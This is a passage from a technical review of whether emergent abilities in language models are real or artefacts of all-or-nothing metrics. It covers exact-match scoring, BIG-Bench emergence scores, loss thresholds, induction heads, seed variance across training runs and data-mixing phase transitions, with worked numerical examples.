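Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two wrong tokens and adds less than 3 points to exact match, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 removes two more and adds 32 points. A plot of exact match would look flat and then climb steeply, even though the number of wrong tokens falls steadily.

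The independence assumption is false. When a model adds two numbers, for example, one wrong carry can make the next digit wrong too. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false and defend the formula only as an approximation that reproduces the shape of the published curves. When errors cluster, the distortion is smaller. In the extreme case, where a model gets either every token right or every token wrong, exact match equals *p*.

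A longer answer shifts the exact-match curve to the right on a logarithmic size axis without making it steeper. In the formula, multiplying *L* by ten has the same effect on the score as multiplying the loss by ten, which under a power law is equivalent to shrinking the model by a fixed factor. Improvement on longer answers looks more abrupt because the flat start of the curve then falls among the model sizes that researchers tested.

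The steepness depends on how fast the loss on the task falls. Berti and colleagues cite accuracies on three-digit addition of 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. In the formula, *L* times the loss equals the negative logarithm of accuracy, which is 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22 for the three models. Each doubling of the parameters divided the loss by about 1.7 between the first two models and by about 1.9 between the last two. This decline is close to steady, so one smooth curve can fit the apparent jump from 8% to 80%.

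The loss on addition also fell much faster than the loss on general text, which Kaplan and colleagues found dropped by only about 5% when the parameters doubled. If the loss on addition had fallen that slowly after 13 billion parameters, the largest model would have scored about 12%. Exact-match scoring can explain the shape of this curve, but not why larger models improved so much faster at addition than at predicting text.

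### GPT-3's arithmetic, scored twice

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Given two solved examples, the models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. Schaeffer and colleagues then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to get the right answer. On this metric, the models improved gradually with size. The distance also grew roughly in proportion to the length of the answer, as the formula predicts.

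On a larger set of test problems, every model did better than chance even under exact match, including the small models that had previously scored zero. Each extra digit in the answer cut accuracy by roughly the same factor.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, propose PassUntil, a method for measuring very low success rates. Researchers sample answers to each question until one is correct. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will need about 1,000 samples on average, so researchers can use the number of samples to estimate a success rate that a test with one attempt per question would probably record as zero. Berti and colleagues list PassUntil among the methods for forecasting abilities. Forecasters can extend a trend from one success in 10,000 to one in 1,000, but they cannot see that trend if both rates are recorded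 as zero. The method needs an easy way to check each answer, and it is little help with multiple-choice questions, because random guessing soon produces the right letter.

Berti and colleagues reject the conclusion that Schaeffer and colleagues drew from these arithmetic tests, partly because they consider edit distance a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. If a model writes 2724, the edit distance is only one token, although the answer is wrong by 7,000.

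That is a fair description of edit distance, but Schaeffer and colleagues only need a metric that measures progress digit by digit, and 2724 has three of its four digits right. The bigger problem is that some of this progress may have nothing to do with addition. A model that has learned only to write four random digits will get one in ten right on average, for an average distance of at most 3.6. It would score better than a model that replies with a sentence, though neither can add. The distance shows gradual progress at addition only if it falls below what a model could reach without adding.

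Another dispute is over the logarithmic axis that Schaeffer and colleagues used to plot accuracy on the larger test. On this axis, a rise from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much space as a rise from 10% to 100%. Berti and colleagues reply that accuracy still goes from below 10% to almost 100% between the models of around 10 billion parameters and the largest one. They're right that this rise is large on any axis, but the logarithmic axis can show whether the smaller models were already on a trend, and they seem to have been.

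Seeing a trend afterwards is easier than forecasting from it. Schaeffer and colleagues did not predict the 175-billion-parameter model's score from the three smaller models, and they had no model in the 26-fold size gap between it and the next largest. Berti and colleagues point out that the formula matches the data only qualitatively, with no error bounds or statistical tests.

### Which metrics produce jumps on BIG-Bench

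Outside researchers could not access most of the other models with reported jumps, so Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that jumps caused by the models should appear under any reasonable metric, while jumps caused by the scoring should be concentrated under a few.

Srivastava and colleagues (2022), who created BIG-Bench, had already proposed two measures for the shape of a scaling curve: linearity, for steady improvement, and breakthroughness, for a sudden rise. Schaeffer and colleagues used a formula from the same work that compares the total change in score with the typical step from one model to the next:

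$$\text{emergence score} = \frac{\pm\,(\max y - \min y)}{\sqrt{\text{median}\left((y_i - y_{i-1})^2\right)}}$$

Here the $y_i$ are the scores of successively larger models, and the sign is positive when the model with the best score is larger than the model with the worst. In an example from Berti and colleagues, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The scores rise by 85 points in total, in steps of 5, 10 and 70. The median step is 10, so the emergence score is 85/10 = 8.5.

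By this formula, at most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues counted only emergence scores above 100, a cut-off that does not appear in the text of the Schaeffer paper. Berti and colleagues find this too strict and suggest scores between 20 and 100 might also count, although their own example scores below 20.

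Any fixed cut-off for the emergence score is awkward because the score is very sensitive to noise among the small models. If five models score 1, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 70, the emergence score is about 271. If the first four score 1, 2, 1 and 2 instead, it drops to 69, though the jump at the end is almost the same.

The main result from BIG-Bench uses jumps that Jason Wei, the first author of the emergent-abilities survey, had labelled by hand, so it does not depend on a cut-off. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted his list by metric and found jumps under only four of the 39 metrics. Two of those, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps.

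This is good evidence that reported jumps and all-or-nothing scoring are associated. How strong it is depends on what share of all BIG-Bench results use these two metrics. If nine in ten did, chance alone would produce a figure close to 92%. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this concern by noting that BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to the same task, and the other metrics rarely show a jump.

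Multiple-choice grade needs a different explanation from exact match, since the answer can be as short as one letter. The grade is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.33 and a wrong one 0.34, and a slightly larger model reverses the two. The grade goes from 0 to 1, although each probability changes by only 0.01.

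The grading rule explains a jump on one question, but a benchmark averages many. If models start answering different questions correctly at different sizes, the average will rise smoothly. For the average to jump, models have to start answering many questions correctly at about the same size, and the grading rule does not explain why they would.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-scored LaMDA's published BIG-Bench outputs on four multiple-choice tasks. LaMDA's jumps disappeared when they replaced the original multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, a continuous metric based on the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. Berti and colleagues count only three jumps that disappeared, because one task, about Swahili proverbs, did not show a jump under the original grade either.

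Chance could also produce some jumps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations at around a million, though these figures multiply to only about 88,000. Even among 88,000 curves, a few would probably look abrupt by chance.

### Jumps made to order

To test whether a metric can create a jump, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce one deliberately in image networks, where they knew of no reported jumps. They trained a series of autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. As the layer got wider, the average reconstruction error fell smoothly, but the number of images with an error below a fixed cut-off stayed flat and then rose abruptly.

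Transformers that classify handwritten characters showed a similar effect. Their accuracy on single images rose smoothly with model size, but their score seemed to jump when they had to label every image in a short sequence correctly to get credit. A convolutional network, an older type of image classifier, gave the same result on handwritten digits.

These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump when the underlying error has none. They don't show how many of the jumps in language models arose that way, because the researchers could pick a cut-off or sequence length that gave the curve they wanted.

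### Earlier checks with partial credit

Before the 2023 paper, Srivastava and colleagues had noticed that some abrupt curves on BIG-Bench became smooth under metrics that allow partial credit. Wei, Tay and colleagues followed this up with six tasks on which LaMDA's scores jump. Among models of up to 27 billion parameters, the ordinary scores stayed near random while the loss on the right answers kept falling. Small models were improving in a way that the ordinary scores didn't capture, as Schaeffer and colleagues would later argue.

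The details fit their formula less well. Three of the six tasks (modified arithmetic, phonetic transliteration and word unscrambling) require the model to write out an answer. On all three, Wei, Tay and colleagues saw an "elbow" in the loss curve at the model size where the ordinary score began to rise sharply. The formula assumes that loss follows a power law with no such bend. On these tasks, the metric can explain why small models scored zero, but probably not all of the later rise.

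On the other three tasks, which are multiple choice, the loss fell for the wrong options as well as the correct one. This is possible because larger models give fewer probabilities very close to zero. Only at a certain size did the two separate, and accuracy rose substantially at that point. A falling loss on the correct option therefore doesn't show that a model has begun to tell right answers from wrong ones. (One of these tasks, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions, so a single question is worth three percentage points.)

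Wei, Tay and colleagues also scored three written-answer tasks with every metric BIG-Bench provided, including BLEU and ROUGE, which give credit for overlap with a reference text. The jumps remained. Berti and colleagues cite this result against Schaeffer and colleagues, along with a sudden rise in BLEU on French-to-English translation.

But a metric can give partial credit and still be far from linear. BLEU multiplies together the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences, so the score is zero if no four-word sequence matches. In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, a three-word output scores zero even though it is identical to its reference. In their simulations, BLEU and a version of ROUGE both fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly, for instance from 5% to 10%. Their explanation would therefore predict a jump under either metric. Wei, Tay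 and colleagues also used BLEURT, which these simulations did not cover, so this defence of their explanation is incomplete.

Schaeffer and colleagues became more cautious during 2023. In their May preprint, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and allowed that other jumps may be real. They mention that the power law itself might have a break, or that models might learn language as many separate small skills, so that a task needing several of them becomes possible only once a model is large enough to have them all.

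### A threshold that continuous metrics do not remove

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted benchmark scores against pre-training loss (the loss on the training text) instead of model size. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested a saved copy about every 43 billion tokens.

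On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese version of GSM8K), all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then gradually improved. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and these models stayed close to chance on the same four benchmarks.

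To check whether the metric was responsible, Du and colleagues re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The average probability of the correct option stayed at chance until the loss reached the same value. The Brier score, for which lower is better, began to improve earlier, but they argue this did not reflect any ability to answer the questions.

The argument compares two models that ignore the question. Each question has four options, which are correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 0.25 gets 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score without knowing anything about the subject. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model has connected questions with answers, and the tested models reached that only after their loss fell below 2.2.

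Du and colleagues think the same problem affects the LaMDA results. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options, because the smallest model's score would otherwise be implausibly low. This division would put chance at 0.25 for two options, 0.1875 for four and 0.16 for five. If they are right, only the largest LaMDA model beat chance, and the smooth curve mostly shows smaller models becoming less overconfident.

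The flat stretch on MMLU is unlikely to be due to a small test, because the benchmark has 14,042 questions and the standard error at 25% accuracy is under half a point. The multiple-choice format can't be the whole explanation either, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that the four benchmarks that improved late are harder. The evidence on GSM8K is weaker. They scored it only by exact match, so its flat stretch could still be the effect that Schaeffer and colleagues describe.

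Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve on MMLU and C-Eval, with no sudden leap. Past the threshold, scores climb gradually as the loss falls, which is compatible with the view that models improve smoothly. But someone who had only models with a loss above 2.2 would have had no useful trend to extend on either exam, whichever of the three metrics they used. So Schaeffer and colleagues' claim that better metrics make progress predictable fails in this case.

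A threshold in loss also implies one in model size. For a fixed amount of training data, Du and colleagues write the loss as $L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, where $L_\infty$ is again the floor and $N_0$ is a constant. A model gets below a threshold loss η when

$$N \ge N_0\,(\eta - L_{\infty})^{-1/\alpha}$$

More training data also lowers the loss, so a smaller model can cross the same threshold if it trains for longer. Du and colleagues mention that LLaMA-13B can beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute because it was trained on more tokens and better-filtered data. This may partly explain why chain-of-thought prompting begins to help at such different sizes in different model families.

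The value of 2.2 applies only to their data and tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Loss also does not always predict ability so well. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models had the same perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss) but performed very differently on later tasks after a change in the type of data.

Berti and colleagues also report work by Gu and colleagues (2025), who trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. How much the models learned from the biographies about the people in them changed abruptly at a certain model size and at a certain proportion of biographies. Both transitions remained when Gu and colleagues measured them by loss on held-out text. Loss is a continuous metric, so this is more direct evidence than the jumps in BLEU against the view that the choice of metric alone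 explains sudden jumps. Where a jump occurs can also vary between training runs with different random seeds, which re-scoring a single run would not reveal.

### Chain of thought as a product of steps

*Emergent abilities and grokking*, a December 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, accepts the calculation by Schaeffer and colleagues but denies that it makes all emergent abilities a mirage. The post compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many reasoning tasks resemble the hurdle because one wrong step can ruin the answer. It may also be unclear which simpler abilities to track before anyone has solved a complex task.

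The same calculation applies to the steps in a chain of thought. In this invented example, a problem takes four steps, and a model gets each one right with probability *q*, independently of the others. It can't recover from a mistake, so it reaches the right answer with probability *q*⁴. When it answers directly, it is right 5% of the time. Writing out the steps helps if

$$q^4 > 0.05, \quad \text{that is, if } q > 0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.47$$

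The table compares the two methods as *q* rises in equal steps. The last column is the reduction in loss on the final answer.

| Probability *q* that a step is right | Correct with steps | Gain over direct answers, in points | Gain over direct answers, in loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.2% | −4.8 | −3.44 |
| 0.4 | 2.6% | −2.4 | −0.67 |
| 0.6 | 13.0% | +8.0 | +0.95 |
| 0.8 | 41.0% | +36.0 | +2.10 |
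| 1.0 | 100% | +95.0 | +3.00 |

The technique goes from harmful to helpful at 0.47, even though the model's reliability on each step improves smoothly. This would meet Wei, Tay and colleagues' definition of an emergent technique. The pattern is similar to the GSM8K results, where written steps slightly hurt most of the smallest models and greatly helped the largest.

The crossover rises with the number of steps and with the model's accuracy when it answers directly. With eight steps, *q* would have to exceed about 0.69, and with two, only 0.22. If the model got 18% correct without steps, roughly the score of the largest PaLM on GSM8K, a four-step chain would need *q* above 0.65.

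In real chains of thought, models sometimes correct a mistake, problems differ in length, and misunderstanding the question can make every later step wrong. These complications would shift the crossover or make it less sharp. The example shows only that gradual improvement alone can produce a crossover, so a crossover is not by itself evidence that a new ability has appeared.

### What a change of metric cannot remove

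This critique applies less to a comparison of two prompts on the same model than to a curve across model sizes. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 39 points higher on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting than without it. Both sets of answers were scored by exact match, and the benchmark has 1,319 test problems, so the model got about 500 more of them right. A different metric could change the reported size of the gain, but those additional answers would still be correct.

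The apparent size of the gap and the way it grows depend on the metric. In the last two columns of the invented example, the gain in points grows faster as *q* rises, while the gain in loss grows more slowly. Both gains are calculated from the same success rates and change sign at the same value of *q*.

PaLM's results have the same ambiguity. Between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, the gain on GSM8K from chain-of-thought prompting almost doubled, from 20 points to 39, but the prompting roughly tripled the score at both sizes. The benefit therefore grew with model size when measured in points but hardly changed as a ratio, so anyone claiming that it grows needs to specify which measure they mean.

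Changing the metric can even reverse which method scores better. Suppose one method gets a four-digit sum exactly right half the time and all four digits wrong the other half, while another always gets exactly one digit wrong. The first method scores 50% on exact match and the second scores 0%, but the first averages two wrong digits per sum and the second only one. Partial credit is useful for tracking whether a model is getting closer to a skill, but exact match is the better guide for choosing a method to do sums with.

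## Abrupt changes within and between training runs

Changing the metric can smooth a curve across model sizes, but it can't show what happens between those sizes, which often differ by a factor of ten or more. A single training run gives a finer view because researchers can save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, every few dozen or few hundred steps and test each one. They can often measure the loss, which is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the cause of an abrupt drop. They can also compare checkpoints from just before and just after the drop to look for what changed inside the network.

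### How an induction head copies a pattern

The best-studied case is the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the same text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how it works with a second head in an earlier layer.

Suppose a story has mentioned "Zora Quill" once, with each name a single token, and has just reached "Zora" again. A head in the earlier layer has given each token some information about the token before it, so the position of "Quill" shows that "Zora" came before. In a later-layer head, the query from the second "Zora" matches keys that contain "preceded by Zora", so most of the attention weight goes to the position of "Quill", the best match. This head then copies "Quill" into its output, which raises the probability of "Quill" as the next token.

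The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in training. It normally needs at least two layers, because the key for "Quill" must include information about a neighbouring token, which only an earlier layer can supply.

### When induction heads form

Language models usually predict the later tokens of a text better than the early ones because they have more context to use. Olsson and colleagues call this in-context learning and measure it as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. They analyzed 34 Transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. After the rise, the models gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability they gave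 the correct 50th token, up from at most 1.16 times.

Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. The training loss also has a small bump in this window. Because the loss averages over every kind of token, Olsson and colleagues take the bump as a sign of a widespread change in the model.

The changes in individual predictions look like copying. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at finishing the repeated name "Dursley", but worse at predicting "Potter" when "Mrs Potter" first appeared, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

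Two things that happen together may still have separate causes, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In the altered models, each head blends the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets α for each head, and σ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. The key for "Quill" now contains information about "Zora" without requiring an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it sooner than usual. The team also removed heads one at a time from trained models. In small models with only attention layers, nearly all in-context learning depended on the induction heads.

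The evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning is weaker for larger models, and Olsson and colleagues describe it as correlational. They could not run the removal tests on their full-scale models, and they had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each, mostly at doubling intervals, so two changes can easily fall in the same interval. The network may also learn at this stage how to combine attention layers in general, with induction heads as only one of the results.

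Smaller experiments have since tied the drop in loss more closely to the induction head. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small Transformer had to choose between two labels given in its context. Its accuracy stayed near 50% and then rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses 19 quantities to describe how a minimal model trains, three of which make up the induction head. When training could change only those three, the head formed in much the same way, and slightly sooner. At least in that model, the drop did not depend on another part forming at the same time.

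However, induction heads do not explain the jumps across model sizes. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, helped PaLM with arithmetic at 62 billion parameters but hardly at all at 8 billion. Yet after the window in which induction heads form, the measure of in-context learning was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters, and in large models the window came within the first 1–2% of training.

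### Why attention forms after a plateau

At the start of training, attention is usually spread almost evenly. If only one token in a text of 512 matters, it gets about 1/512 of the weight, and the rest of the network learns very little from it. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation with a task designed for the purpose. The input is a sequence of *T* random vectors with *d* entries each, and the right answer is a fixed linear transformation of the last vector. A model has to learn both to attend to the last vector and to apply the transformation.

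Their simplest model has one attention score for each position and one weight matrix. Let *w* be the matrix's progress towards the right transformation, and Δ*a* the lead of the last position's score over the others. Both start at zero, and early in training they change at these rates:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \frac{1 + \Delta a}{T\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt} \approx \frac{w}{T\sqrt{d}}$$

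While *w* is zero, Δ*a* can't grow, because finding the right vector doesn't help until the matrix can use it. The matrix learns slowly at first because the relevant vector is a small part of its input. Once both have made some progress, each speeds up the other.

Softmax makes the change even steeper. With 512 positions, if the last position's score leads the others by 0, 3, 6 and 9, it gets about 0.2%, 4%, 44% and 94% of the attention. The loss therefore barely moves for a long time and then falls quickly.

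In this model the plateau's length is roughly proportional to *T*√*d*, so doubling the sequence length doubles the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues then trained an ordinary Transformer with two layers and four heads on a harder version of the task, in which the relevant position varied and a marker identified it. They saw the same plateau and sudden drop, but the plateau's length scaled with *T* and *d* differently than in the first model. The optimizer, the rule for updating the parameters, also made a large difference.

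Zucchet and colleagues also tested associative recall, a task that Transformers usually solve with an induction head. The model sees a list of paired tokens, then one token from a pair, and has to give its partner. With twice as many pairs, the model took almost five times as long to reach 5% accuracy. They suspect that this time grows so quickly because two attention layers have to learn together.

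Repetition in the training data shortened the plateau, so the timing of a jump depends on the data as well as the architecture. When the relevant token appears several times in one sequence, it gets more attention from the start. When a few tokens appear especially often across the training data, the model learns to process those first, and attention then shifts to the right position sooner. On associative recall, repetition within a sequence made the ability appear up to four times as fast, and repetition across sequences up to twice as fast, even on test data with no repetition. Too much repetition taught the model shortcuts, such as answering with the most frequent partner.

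This kind of mutual reinforcement can also occur without attention. Zucchet and colleagues point out that linear networks and simple feed-forward networks can learn abruptly too. The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by two weights and should learn to make their product 1. If both weights start at 0.01, each gets almost no training signal because the other is so small. Under idealised continuous training, the product takes about 2.3 units of time to rise from 0.0001 to 0.01, and about the same time again to reach 0.5. With attention, the network must also find one relevant position among many, so the plateau gets longer as the text does.

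### Why one run per size can mislead

Scaling plots usually show one training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead trained 200 to 250 small Transformers at each size. Models of the same size had the same data and settings and differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the training examples.

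In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. They wrote their answers from the last digit to the first, with hints for matching up the digits. In the other, they learned to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers and then had to produce sequences of 60. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of layers and the width of the network separately.

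At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters: some runs handled the longer problems well and others mostly failed. The proportion of successful runs generally rose smoothly with size, as did their average score. The most common score, however, rose abruptly once the upper cluster became the larger one. When Zhao and colleagues followed one seed number across sizes, the curve could show a sharp jump or an almost steady rise, depending on which seed they picked. (Reusing a seed number does not make models of different sizes start out alike, so each point is effectively a separate draw.)

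In the invented example below, a successful run scores 90% and a failed run scores 5%. The chance of success rises by the same amount from each model size to the next, and three laboratories each train one model per size.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Laboratory C |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5 | 5 | 90 | 5 |
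| 3 | 50% | 47.5 | 5 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 70% | 64.5 | 90 | 90 | 5 |
| 5 | 90% | 81.5 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Laboratory A would report a threshold between sizes 3 and 4, and laboratory B one between sizes 1 and 2. The drop at size 4 might make laboratory C suspicious. With these chances, a laboratory would see a single clean jump about 57% of the time, and none would see the steady rise in the average.

A different metric would not have helped laboratory A, because its models at sizes 3 and 4 really do differ. Zhao and colleagues checked this on the addition task by taking the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaging it over all the answers. They used the highest loss because one wrong digit in 40 hardly changes an average over the tokens. The runs still formed two clusters on this continuous metric, which is evidence against the view that continuous metrics always show smooth progress,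 even though the underlying probability changes smoothly.

There was also an ordinary threshold in model size. Successful runs on the addition task appeared suddenly once models had at least three layers, or at least two heads per layer. On the counting task, no single-layer model of any width succeeded on the longer sequences, although all of them counted almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on. These minimum sizes were well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a researcher with one run per size would probably put the threshold too high.

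Random variation can also make larger models look worse. On the counting task, average accuracy fell over part of the range as the networks got wider, then recovered. The average among successful runs rose throughout, so the dip came from fewer runs succeeding.

### Clusters in larger language models

Training a large language model 200 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of public models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter model to random values, then continued training on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

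When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero. At 10%, the runs split into one cluster near zero and another at 25% or above, and beyond 20% all of them scored around chance or better. A score near zero on a test with four options means the model is not giving valid answers, so these clusters mainly separate models that have relearned the answer format from models that have not, and provide little evidence about how models acquire knowledge. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better in every run with the 10% mixture.

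The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on MMLU answers instead of accuracy. With the 5% mixture, clusters appeared in the loss that had not been visible in the accuracy. But the loss on the training text formed one smooth cluster, so ordinary loss curves would not have distinguished the two kinds of model.

A third experiment, on English grammar, shows that runs in the lower cluster haven't always failed to learn. Small Transformers had to turn statements into questions, and their training examples fitted both of two possible rules: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is correct, or move the first auxiliary. On sentences that distinguish the rules, models with three layers mostly scored around 70%. Most runs with six layers scored 100%, while some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently. The larger models followed a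 rule more consistently, but the seed still determined which one they learned.

### Thresholds in the data mixture

Competition between different kinds of training data can also cause a jump. This may explain the abrupt changes, in loss as well as accuracy, that Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They trained models from Pythia, another public family, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on web text mixed with invented biographies. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer.

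Once models passed a certain size, accuracy on the biographies rose quickly from near zero to above 60%. Accuracy for a model with 70 million parameters stayed near zero until biographies made up more than about a quarter of the training text.

More training hardly helped below the threshold. Gu and colleagues extended the 70-million-parameter model's training to 512 billion tokens at a proportion of 20%. Training included each biography around 3,000 times, but the model still memorized almost nothing.

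They explain this by treating a model as having a limited capacity to store information. Training minimises a weighted average of the loss on the two kinds of text, so capacity should go wherever it reduces that average most. As an invented example, suppose biographies are a quarter of the training text, and one more unit of capacity would reduce the loss on them by 1. The same unit would reduce the loss on web text by 0.5 in a small model, but by only 0.2 in a large one that has already learned the easier patterns. Using the unit for biographies would reduce the average loss by 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 in either model. Using it for web text would reduce the average by 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 in the small model and 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 in the large one. The small model therefore achieves the lowest average loss by not learning the biographies, and the large one by learning them. Because every biography is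 equally common, once one is worth learning, most of the others are too.

On this account, a model can change abruptly on one kind of data while improving smoothly on the rest, and the threshold can still be predictable. Gu and colleagues derive a power law between model size and the critical proportion, and confirm it on the biographies and on facts from Wikipedia. But a laboratory that tested a data set only on small models could wrongly conclude that it was useless. Gu and colleagues also find similar thresholds when they replace part of a mathematics data set with exercises on the slope of a line, so the effect is not limited to memorising facts.

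### Transitions hidden in the average loss

Averaging can explain why loss curves are usually smooth even if such transitions are common. Suppose a model learns 100 equally important skills, each in a single step, at even intervals during training. The average loss then falls in 100 small, equal steps and looks like a straight line. The induction-head bump is visible only because copying improves predictions for so many tokens at once.

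Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for these steps with a method they call POLCA. It separates the loss by training example and also by the direction in which the parameters moved. To a first approximation, the change in loss on example *x* between two checkpoints is

$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

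Here θ is the parameters and each *b* is a direction. Each term multiplies the slope of the loss in that direction by the distance the parameters moved along it. The method uses the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, adds a correction for that curvature, and groups examples whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tried this on a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, such as tens and hundreds. POLCA also separated the examples that required carrying a digit. The model learned to carry on its own timeline, which even the loss on individual examples didn't reveal, because one answer can depend on several skills.

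The method is better at finding shared skills than at proving that the model learned them suddenly. It marks a breakthrough where the change in loss accelerates most, and even a gradual curve has such a point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports that the word statistics of a 3.6-million-parameter model went through a transition that does not appear in its loss curve. This is even weaker evidence of sudden learning, since it comes from one small model trained on Shakespeare.

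### From small models to large ones

These experiments give convincing evidence about mechanisms because the tasks are simple, but that also makes it hard to estimate how many jumps in large models the same mechanisms explain. A network trained only to add has one main skill to learn, whereas a large language model learns many at once, and doing well on a benchmark may require several of them.

Random variation between training runs could explain the exact position of some published thresholds. It is less likely to explain the overall pattern in chain-of-thought prompting, because GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM all gained more on arithmetic at larger sizes, and chance would have had to favour the larger models in all three families. Chance could more easily explain odd results, such as a medium-sized model in one family beating a larger one in another, but differences in training data explain these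 equally well. Researchers would need repeated runs to separate the two explanations.

Jumps during training and jumps across model sizes may also have different causes. Zucchet and colleagues note that most charts of emergence in large models use training compute, which combines model size with length of training. A model could cross a threshold on such a chart because it is larger, because it trained past a plateau, or both. Du and colleagues' finding that some exam scores rise above chance at a particular loss is ambiguous in the same way, since a model can reach that loss by being larger or by training longer.

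Inspecting the networks could help, but Berti and colleagues observe that most of the 137 emergent abilities catalogued by Wei, Tay and colleagues have not been tested this way. Reports that a model suddenly starts to reflect on its answers during reinforcement learning need the same scrutiny, with closely spaced checkpoints and more than one run.

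## Attention against recurrent networks at equal compute

An attention head can form abruptly during training, but that doesn't make a network with attention abruptly better than one without it. To compare the two, researchers have to train both with the same compute, preferably at several levels. But the early evidence for attention came from machine translation, where teams mostly compared finished systems.

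### Translation, 2014 to 2018

The first neural translation systems used one recurrent network to compress the source sentence into a fixed-length vector and another to generate the translation from that vector. They translated long sentences much worse than short ones. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio let the second network attend to every position in the source sentence each time it generated a word, which removed most of the loss of quality on long sentences. Both networks were still recurrent, so this result isolates the effect of attention better than a comparison between an LSTM and a Transformer.

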